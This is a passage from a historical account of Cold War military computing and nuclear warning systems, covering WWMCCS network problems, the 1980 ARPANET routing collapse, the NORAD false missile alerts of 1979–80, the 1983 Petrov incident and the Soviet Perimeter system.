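The Pentagon called the report inaccurate and misleading. General Hillman Dickinson, who directed command and control systems for the Joint Chiefs, said that the computers did well in routine work and that no command would give them up. According to a leaked Pentagon document, problems arose only when users made extraordinary demands. Dickinson was probably right that the computers had become useful, but WWMCCS was meant to help in a crisis, when demands are extraordinary. The Pentagon had also given GAO only about two-thirds of the information it asked for, which weakens the Pentagon's complaint about accuracy.

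Honeywell agreed with much of the criticism but argued that most of it concerned how the Pentagon had set up and used the equipment. The military version of the operating software was more than five years behind the company's current products, and the IMPs used 15-year-old technology. Honeywell also said that WIN no longer needed to route every terminal through a host computer, and that the company had been ready for several years to supply a better method. It proposed to modify the computers in place and provide newer software.

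GAO objected that this would give Honeywell more business without letting other companies compete, and that replacing the machines might cost less. GAO and Honeywell also disagreed about the original purchase. Honeywell said that the interactive database the Pentagon had asked for in 1970 was generally beyond the technology of the time. GAO replied that suitable technology had been commercially available, and that it had told the Pentagon so almost ten months before the contract.

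Honeywell's admission that the standard computers needed changes is good evidence for GAO's main point, even though the company had an interest in selling upgrades. The network kept growing anyway and had 20 sites by 1981.

### Keeping secrets on shared computers

The more headquarters shared their computers, the harder it became to keep secrets. An officer in one command might be cleared for only some of the files on another command's computer. WIN's encryption devices protected data on the lines between sites, but they did not stop users who had signed on from reading files they were not cleared to see.

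The Pentagon wanted multilevel security, in which one computer serves people with different clearances at once and shows each of them only what they are allowed to see. This is difficult because everyone's data passes through the same memory, and the operating system has to keep data at different levels separate. A single error in the operating system might let a user with a low clearance read everything. The circuits of the Honeywell 6000 did not support this separation. In 1974 the System Development Corporation, a software company, found major security weaknesses at every WWMCCS site.

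The commands used three substitutes. The alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie kept two entirely separate computer systems, which was expensive and meant updating files by hand. Other sites handled different levels of secrecy at different times of day and had to clear the whole area of secret material at each change. PWIN gave every person and machine the highest clearance in use, Top Secret, even for routine work.

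All three made it harder to share information, which was the network's purpose. Clearing every user was manageable for a small prototype but not for a network that reached NATO's military headquarters in Europe, where allied officers also used WWMCCS. The Pentagon added security filters there as a costly stopgap. It had been studying the general problem since 1967, but the National Security Agency had still not certified any solution as secure when Honeywell wrote to GAO in October 1979.

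### The day the ARPANET stopped

The ARPANET was better built than WIN, but it collapsed on 27 October 1980, after several years without a network-wide disturbance. Rosen, who worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that had built the network's nodes, explained the collapse in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981).

Almost without warning, hardly any node could communicate reliably with any other. Staff at the control centre learned from telephone calls from all over the country that the problem affected the whole network. They restarted the nodes in their own building, and these worked well until they rejoined the network, when they failed in the same way as the rest.

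The cause lay in the messages that nodes used to choose routes. Each node sent an update between one and 12 times a minute, reporting which neighbours it could reach and how long packets took to reach them. Every node that received a new update stored it and forwarded it to all its neighbours. The copy sent back to the neighbour it came from served as a receipt. An update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

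To tell new updates from old ones, each node numbered its own from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. The numbers therefore ran in a circle, like the hours on a clock. If a clock shows 1 and an earlier reading was 11, people assume that two hours have passed, not that the clock has gone back ten. The nodes used a similar rule. Update *n* counted as newer than update *m* if

- *n* was larger than *m*, by 32 or less, or
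- *n* was smaller than *m*, by more than 32.

This works as long as all the updates in circulation are close together in the circle. On 27 October, three updates from node 50 were circulating, numbered 8, 40 and 44.

| Comparison | Difference | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with 8 | 40 is larger by 32 | 40 is newer |
| 44 with 40 | 44 is larger by 4 | 44 is newer |
| 8 with 44 | 8 is smaller by 36 | 8 is newer |

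Each of the three updates, numbered 8, 40 and 44, counted as newer than one of the others, so no node could identify the latest. A node that held 44 accepted 8 and sent it to all its neighbours, then did the same with 40, then with 44, and then with 8 again. Engineers who examined the nodes' memories found long queues of updates in this order: 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44.

In normal operation, updates 8 and 40 could not have circulated at the same time. A node took at least 2 minutes and 40 seconds to get from issuing one to issuing the other, and by then every node would have replaced the older update. Rosen found the explanation by writing the numbers in binary.

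| Number | In binary |
|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 |
| 40 | 101000 |
| 8 | 001000 |

The three updates were identical apart from their numbers, 44, 40 and 8. Losing one bit turns 44 into 40, and losing another turns 40 into 8, so there had probably been only one update, number 44, which faulty hardware had damaged twice. Node 50 had been malfunctioning just before the collapse and was off the network during it. Its neighbour, node 29, was still running but was losing bits.

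The network had some protection against lost bits. Each update carried a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that would no longer match if any bit changed. But when a node had to send an update again, it rebuilt the message from tables in its memory, and it did not verify those tables with a checksum every time it used them. Doing so would have taken too much computing time or memory for a fault that might occur once a year. The hardware could also detect single lost bits, but the engineers had turned that check off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the node until somebody went to restart it.

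Three small messages could stop the whole network because nodes gave routing updates high priority. The endless updates filled nearly all of a node's memory for incoming messages and used most of its computing time. Neighbouring nodes exchanged short test messages to check the line between them. A node with no room to receive these messages marked a working line as dead and stopped using it.

Restarting a node cleared its memory, but its neighbours immediately sent it the three updates again. If the engineers could have restarted every node at the same moment, the trouble would have ended, because no node would have had a copy left to pass on.

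Instead, they told every node to ignore updates from node 50. They worked out this fix within an hour but took several more hours to apply it. Sending a correction to all the nodes usually took minutes, but this time the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed, and most of them were unattended. Although the ARPANET, like Baran's design, could route messages without a centre, it still depended on one for repairs.

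This was a true cascading failure, and the network's speed made it worse because the routing method spread bad updates to every node as fast as good ones, in a tenth of a second. The same fault cannot explain why PWIN's sites seemed to go down together in March 1977, because the ARPANET adopted this routing method only about a year and a half before its collapse.

To prevent a repeat, the engineers changed "by 32 or less" in the first part of the rule to "by less than 32". Update 40 then no longer counted as newer than 8, which broke the circle. Other circles remained possible, because under the new rule 20 is newer than 0, 40 is newer than 20, and 0 is newer than 40. Rosen warned that nobody could guarantee against related faults. He wanted each node to detect when any of its programs was using too much of the machine, and then to shut itself down in a state from which the control centre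 could restart it.

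## The NORAD false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers sent other command posts false reports of Soviet missiles. The computers kept running during these failures, unlike WIN and the ARPANET, whose users soon noticed a network failure because their messages stopped getting through. On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live displays, and on 3 and 6 June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show random numbers of missiles. Aircraft took off in response on 9 November and 3 June, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines on both days in June.

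### The 427M computers

NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, opened in 1966. NORAD immediately began planning better computers for it under the project name 427M. In 1972 NORAD started connecting its warning sensors into one system there, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. By 1981 the 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions. Some computers processed missile warnings, and others tracked more than 4,000 man-made objects in orbit.

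GAO blamed many of the project's troubles on the standard WWMCCS computers that the Air Force had forced on NORAD. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software effort, on making the computers' programs respond immediately. It also had to postpone 49 requirements for the warning system because the computers lacked capacity. Eight contractors worked on the project under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD.

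The system came into use in 1979, but NORAD did not expect to finish it until November 1981, five years late. In the meantime, engineers tested new software on the computers that handled live warnings. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

### How officers judged a warning

The 427M computer system sent warning data to the command posts at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie. Officers there could discuss a doubtful warning in a missile display conference, then escalate it to a threat assessment conference and finally to a missile attack conference, which included the president. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted the conferences held over 18 months.

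| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about 12 routine conferences a day in the first half of 1980, nearly three times the 1979 rate. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also responded to other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Officers also held a conference when a change to a sensor might produce odd readings. They held one threat assessment conference for about every 960 missile display conferences, and no conference concerned a real attack.

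These figures leave out false messages that came from the computers and communications equipment alone. NORAD's staff thought such messages occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

The officers got plenty of practice from so many conferences, but they also learned to expect every warning to be false. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote after the November alert that such events were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

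At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. A threat assessment conference resolved the alert by comparing data from different sensors, which was the main safeguard against false alerts. The radar had been tracking part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

Odom (1979) told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, about the call in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The rules called for the Pentagon duty officer to move to a higher conference that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but the officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.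 He could have connected the president at once, but the data were uncertain.

The duty officer was right not to follow the procedure exactly. According to a White House table of emergency calls published by the National Security Archive, even a "medium" assessment from NORAD would have immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

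Five weeks later, the false information came from the computers themselves. Engineers were testing the 427M system with a simulated Soviet attack, and part of the simulation passed into NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts. According to the National Security Archive, the display showed 1,400 missiles, including more than 200 from submarines.

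Test data had already caused a false alarm in 1962, when a simulated launch from Cuba confused the radar operators at Moorestown. The 1979 simulation was more dangerous because it was designed to look like a full attack and appeared at several headquarters at once.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct data from the satellites and radars did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained this in a top-secret report to Carter and wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Odom (1979) forwarded the report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*.

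The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times. The test data went out for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. The eight minutes may include the formal announcement, which came after officers had concluded there was none.

By then ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off. Neither the president nor the Secretary of Defense was on board the command post. Brown listed both launches among the things that needed to be corrected.

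Accounts differ on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in playing down the incident, but he was writing to Carter in secret within two weeks of it, so his account is more reliable on this point.

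### Why the "wrong tape" story is too simple

Newspapers reported at the time that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still repeats the story that a technician inserted the tape by mistake.

NORAD investigated the 1979 false alert for four months but could not establish how a recording got from a test into the live system, and this remains unexplained. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault in the message generator recorder, the device involved, and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. A recording was certainly involved. *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a State Department telegram for briefing NATO allies, describes the data as part of a recorded test scenario.

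White House officials were no better informed. *National Security Policy*, a document collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes the notes officials wrote on Brown's report. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the report "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could tell what had happened. Carter wrote that the alert was a serious mistake and that Brown should have told him immediately.

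The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also objected that the world could be on the brink of disaster without the president's knowledge, in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter on 13 November. He wanted such errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", although Carter's own note shows that Brezhnev was right that the president had not known.

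Brown was more reassured, concluding that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Officers had stopped this error before it reached the bombers and missiles, but by then it had spread to other headquarters and 11 aircraft had taken off in response.

### How one digit became an attack

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts and to Canadian headquarters in Ottawa to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, except that they had zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

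A minicomputer in the communications system took the results from NORAD's main computer, put them into this format and sent them out. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the minicomputer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The errors appeared in random positions and in messages to random command posts. A space that should have contained 000 might contain 002 in a message to SAC and 200 in one to the Pentagon.

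One wrong bit can change a 0 to a 2, because the usual four-bit code writes them as 0000 and 0010. NORAD's line check was the same as an attack warning except for the number of missiles, so changing a single bit turned it into a false warning. By contrast, noise on the BOMARC missile's telephone lines had to form a whole pattern of bits before the equipment mistook it for a command.

The stray 2s account for the displays of 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020 missiles, but not for the 9,000 shown at Fort Ritchie on 28 May or the 6 shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. In the same code, 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001, so changing a 0 to either digit means changing two bits, and 9 does not include the bit that turns 0 into 2. The equipment must have corrupted other bits as well, which the official accounts do not explain.

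NORAD's own display received data from the main computer by another route, so it stayed clear while SAC's filled with missiles. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff did not know what their equipment was sending, and truthfully answered that they had no sign of a launch.

### 3 June 1980

The first sign of trouble, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second alert began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June and lasted half an hour. The table combines a memo from Brown to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), with a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive).

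| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
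| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers jumped about in a way no real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

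SAC's direct lines from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars were crucial because they bypassed NORAD's faulty minicomputer. SAC had no direct line from the BMEWS radars, so it could directly check the 2,020 reported intercontinental missiles only against satellite data.

SAC soon told its crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown, the emergency command post aircraft near Washington taxied into position for take-off, and a senior officer then held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays.

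The Pacific Command's aircraft, Blue Eagle, did take off within seven minutes of the alert and stayed up for several hours, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive. NORAD had already assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions, which included launching the aircraft.

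Brzezinski's well-known 3 a.m. phone call from Odom probably came on this night. Robert Gates, a former colleague, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979 in its 2012 collection, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The time fits June better, because the threat assessment conference began at about ten to three. The number is also closer to the false displays of that night than to the 1,400 missiles of November. If the June date is right, officers at the command posts had already stopped believing the data when Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president.

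### 6 June 1980

NORAD added a program to catch the error, then set up its computers exactly as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and Fort Ritchie's 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false number. SAC ended its own alert 13 minutes later. Odom reported that day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the incident had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference and that the emergency command post had not moved. GAO later listed the 6 June incident as a threat assessment conference, apparently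 by mistake.

The chip is the most likely cause, but the evidence is incomplete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Investigators found silver tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses ruled this out as a cause. Ford Aerospace, which had built much of the communications equipment, still concluded that the chip was responsible.

### The repairs

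Engineers changed both the equipment and the rules for responding to it.

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| Tests ran on the live warning computers | A separate test centre, which cost $16 million and started work in September 1980 |
| Line checks had the format of an attack warning | A different format, without missile numbers |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of those messages, and an alarm whenever an attack warning went out |
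| Nothing confirmed that a message matched the original data | Error-checking codes |
| SAC alerted its crews on any sign of attack | An order to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |

The error-checking method was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long number, divides it by a number agreed in advance and attaches the remainder. The receiver does the same division and compares the remainders. Real systems use a special kind of binary division, but the idea is the same with ordinary numbers. If the agreed number is 7, a message of 000 has a remainder of 0. If a chip changes the message to 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 4 and rejects the message.

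The sender has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part. Otherwise the remainder will match the wrong number, and the receiver will accept the message. A similar gap contributed to the ARPANET's collapse four months later. Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran into the ARPANET problem, also helped design NORAD's check.

After 6 June NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Unlike the second computer in a SAGE centre, this backup could protect against a programming mistake. However, the switch left NORAD's staff without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a secure telephone connection open at all times, so an officer who saw missiles on a display could check with the others at once.

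The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered military commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. According to NORAD's chronology, SAC could also act if NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning. The details of the new procedures remain secret, and the government withheld the passage explaining them when it released the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

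### Whether people stayed in control

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but people had recognised it and prevented anything irrevocable. The senators thought that, in this sense, "the total system worked properly".

SAC's bombers did not taxi during the false alerts, whereas in November 1961 half the force had lined up for take-off after a telephone failure. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) defended SAC's quick reaction. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to prepare those on the ground at any sign of missiles, however doubtful.

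People decided whether to retaliate, but they had almost no discretion over the early precautions, because SAC had instructed its duty controller to alert the crews on any indication of attack. SAC therefore reacted the same way on 6 June as it had three days earlier, even though everyone knew that NORAD's computers had a fault. Forces moved on false data in all three alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan later used these alerts to argue that military organisations learn too little from such mistakes.

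The senators noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided the data were false. They wondered whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system, and whether any checklist could cover every situation. Brown, who called the situation "very serious" in his first memo to Carter, worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one.

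The new rule for SAC increased the danger of reacting too late, because bomber crews waiting for confirmation would lose time in a real attack. Schelling had described this tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms in 1958.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing rather than in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Better chips and message formats would make false alerts rarer but would not give the president more time.

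### What the auditors found

Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed poor management and slow purchasing for weaknesses in the warning system, though not for the June alerts. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the system, and the same purchasing rules applied to its computers as to payroll machines. The senators wanted one commander to manage the equipment. They also wanted to keep the decision about whether an attack was real separate from the response, so that no one would have to handle both under extreme pressure.

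GAO agreed about the management but found no evidence that the purchasing rules caused the delays or the false alerts. It judged the alerts preventable and traced them to faulty test procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. It expected false reports from the sensors to continue, because no designer could foresee every object or event that might resemble a missile. It also repeated its advice to free NORAD from the standard WWMCCS computers.

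In September 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), NORAD had added backup systems, but its computers and those of other commands did not process data identically, so two posts could get different results from the same warning. The central command post was still waiting for a power supply to keep its computers running through an electrical failure, a need GAO had called urgent in 1981. Modern computers would not be ready before 1992.

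## Whether two opposed warning systems could drive each other to war, 1974 to 1993

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely signalled that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. NORAD had had similar false alarms in 1979 and 1980. By 1983 each country's sensors monitored the other's forces around the clock, and several American scholars were arguing that the two warning systems could push each other towards war in a crisis.

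### Sunlight over Montana

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye", which the Soviet military had accepted for service only nine months earlier. As Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, American warning satellites looked down at the whole face of the Earth, while the Soviet ones looked sideways at its edge, so that a rising missile would show up against black space. The slanting view also passed through a lot of air, which absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from clouds and snow.

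Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* why this probably failed. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, pointed at the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox high clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected it straight at the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. As different clouds reflected the light, the computer counted one launch and then several more.

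The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch, and Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. He did not expect a surprise attack, although relations were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, according to RFE/RL.

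Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a more detailed account. In it, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov then reported his judgement that it was false. This fits Petrov's recollection of callers asking him for information, and suggests that he probably could not control whether the alarm was sent.

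A commission reported to the minister of defence that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to blame him for the failings of a system the military had rushed into service. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, because the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once.

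### What the Soviet leaders would have done

Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 was "somewhat exaggerated". At least three command centres were above Petrov's, and at most they would have prompted the country's leaders to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the lines that could carry a launch order but did not launch anything. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet radars were on Soviet territory and detected missiles late, so launching on their warning would have been extremely risky.

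Some Soviet insiders described a faster response. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told Hines and Mishulovich in 1992 that his main objective had been a system that could launch missiles as soon as it detected an attack. Satellites would report American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm them about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles were ready in 60 seconds. By these figures, the leaders would have had almost 13 minutes to decide after radar confirmation.

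In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe their own command system could survive an attack. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, lists launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine.

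Part of this disagreement is about the difference between what the equipment could do and what the leaders meant to do. Korobushin built the capability, but that does not prove a General Secretary would have used it. A Soviet general recalled in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise and wanted to know whether it was "definitely an exercise".

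The disagreement matters less for Petrov's alarm, because Korobushin's system also waited for the radars, and sunlight on a cloud gives no radar echo. Forden worries that the Soviet Union might have launched if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles instead of five. A false alarm of that size would have been far more frightening, but the radars should have picked up any real missiles about 16 minutes after the first report, and they would have detected nothing.

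The Soviet Union had other false alerts, two of which resemble NORAD's mistake with test data. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, a computer treated an American missile path used for calibration as real.

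In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, because the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This was reassuring, but it also suggested that the centres might ignore a real order.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared a decapitating strike, an American attack that would kill them before they could give any order. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Work on it began in 1974, and it entered service in 1985.

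*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A control post simulating the war room sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which transmitted a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which were fired 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

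In a war, Perimeter would have worked roughly as follows.

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Giving permission in a crisis | The country's leaders, by a deliberate order |
| Checking that contact with the leaders had gone | Communications equipment |
| Checking for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Sensors for such things as light, shock and radiation |
| Ordering the command rockets to launch | Disputed: the duty crew, or the equipment itself |
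| Sending launch codes to the nuclear missiles | The rockets, for 20 to 50 minutes in flight |
| Firing missiles from their silos | Automatic equipment, without the local crews |

Korobushin said that nobody would have needed to push a button, though the system was off except in a crisis. The blogger Rijmenants (2010) relays a similar account from Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee. In Blair's version, a small team was present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". In Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), the crew had a real decision to make. A few officers in a deep bunker would launch the rockets only after checking that they had permission, that they had lost contact with the leadership and that nuclear weapons had exploded.

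The evidence favours the view that Perimeter needed a human decision to launch. Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and won approval from two senior officials. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin. Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had described the trigger to Hines as a working system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Perimeter was originally meant to launch by itself unless it received a stop order within a set time. The planners dropped this idea because they might not have been able to stop the launch.

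*Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, the party official in charge of the defence industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for fully automatic retaliation. He would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter already retaliated automatically, and a document from the time is stronger evidence than anyone's memory. Podvig thinks some accounts confuse two kinds of automation. The missiles could launch without their local crews, but that does not mean a machine would decide to send the order. How much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had is still unknown.

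Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it did not have to fire before they died. It could also have discouraged the United States from attacking Moscow first, but only if the Americans knew about it. Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American leaders.

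The United States dealt with the same fear by authorizing more people to order retaliation. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders could do so if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In a later article, Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders found such delegation abhorrent and turned to deep bunkers and machinery instead.

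### Alerts that climb in steps

The political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the American and Soviet forces had in effect become parts of one system. Each country's sensors and intelligence services were closely linked to its own weapons, so an alert on one side could cause an alert on the other within hours or even minutes.

Suppose the United States sends its submarines out of port and moves its bombers to more airfields. These are sensible precautions, but a country would also take them before attacking. The Soviet Union detects these moves and sends out its own submarines and mobile missiles. American satellites then show empty harbours and missile garages, and the United States loads more bombers. Each government now has stronger evidence that the other may have decided on war, although neither has done so.

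Soviet planners recognised the problem. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the same precautions and warns that going on high alert could itself escalate a crisis, so most of these steps probably needed an order from the top. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeyev on the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command lines and believed they would recognise an order to release nuclear weapons. In a European war, the Soviets would have wanted to strike NATO's launchers with nuclear weapons before NATO could fire.

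Bracken also worried that harmless events might combine by chance into a false pattern. In November 1956, while Britain and France were fighting in Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian revolt, American commanders received reports in one night that unknown aircraft were over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had come down there, and the Soviet fleet was moving towards the Mediterranean. The aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a routine exercise. A better network would have brought these reports together even faster.

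Bracken compared this with the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's timetable became a reason for the next army to move. Russia's generals told the tsar that mobilising only against Austria would wreck their plan for mobilising against Germany too, and he ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so German generals could not let Russia get ahead in mobilising. Germany declared war on 1 August.

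The historian Marc Trachtenberg objected in 1990 that the leaders of 1914 generally understood that mobilisation meant war and chose it, rather than losing control to their timetables. The comparison is also weak in practice because German mobilisation led directly to an invasion, whereas a bomber alert can end without the bombers taking off, as SAC's did after its lines failed in 1961. But, as Schelling had pointed out, whichever side stands down first may be vulnerable.

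The full spiral that Bracken described never happened. The United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert in May 1960, October 1962 and October 1973, and the Soviet response was limited. Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons, and Soviet missiles were at first kept on duty without their warheads. But Korobushin recalled an order during the Cuban missile crisis to fit the available warheads to the missiles. The order raised Soviet readiness, although he did not say whether the American alert had caused it.

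The closest case may be November 1983, when NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes Soviet documents in which members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, were warned about NATO exercises that autumn. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period", when someone was on duty at the Central Committee every night. Akhromeyev denied that the General Staff had thought war was imminent.

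According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the activity but advised against raising the American alert in response, which ended the sequence of reactions. The board thought he had made a fortunate decision without knowing how worried the Soviet side might be.

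### Vulnerable command and launch on warning

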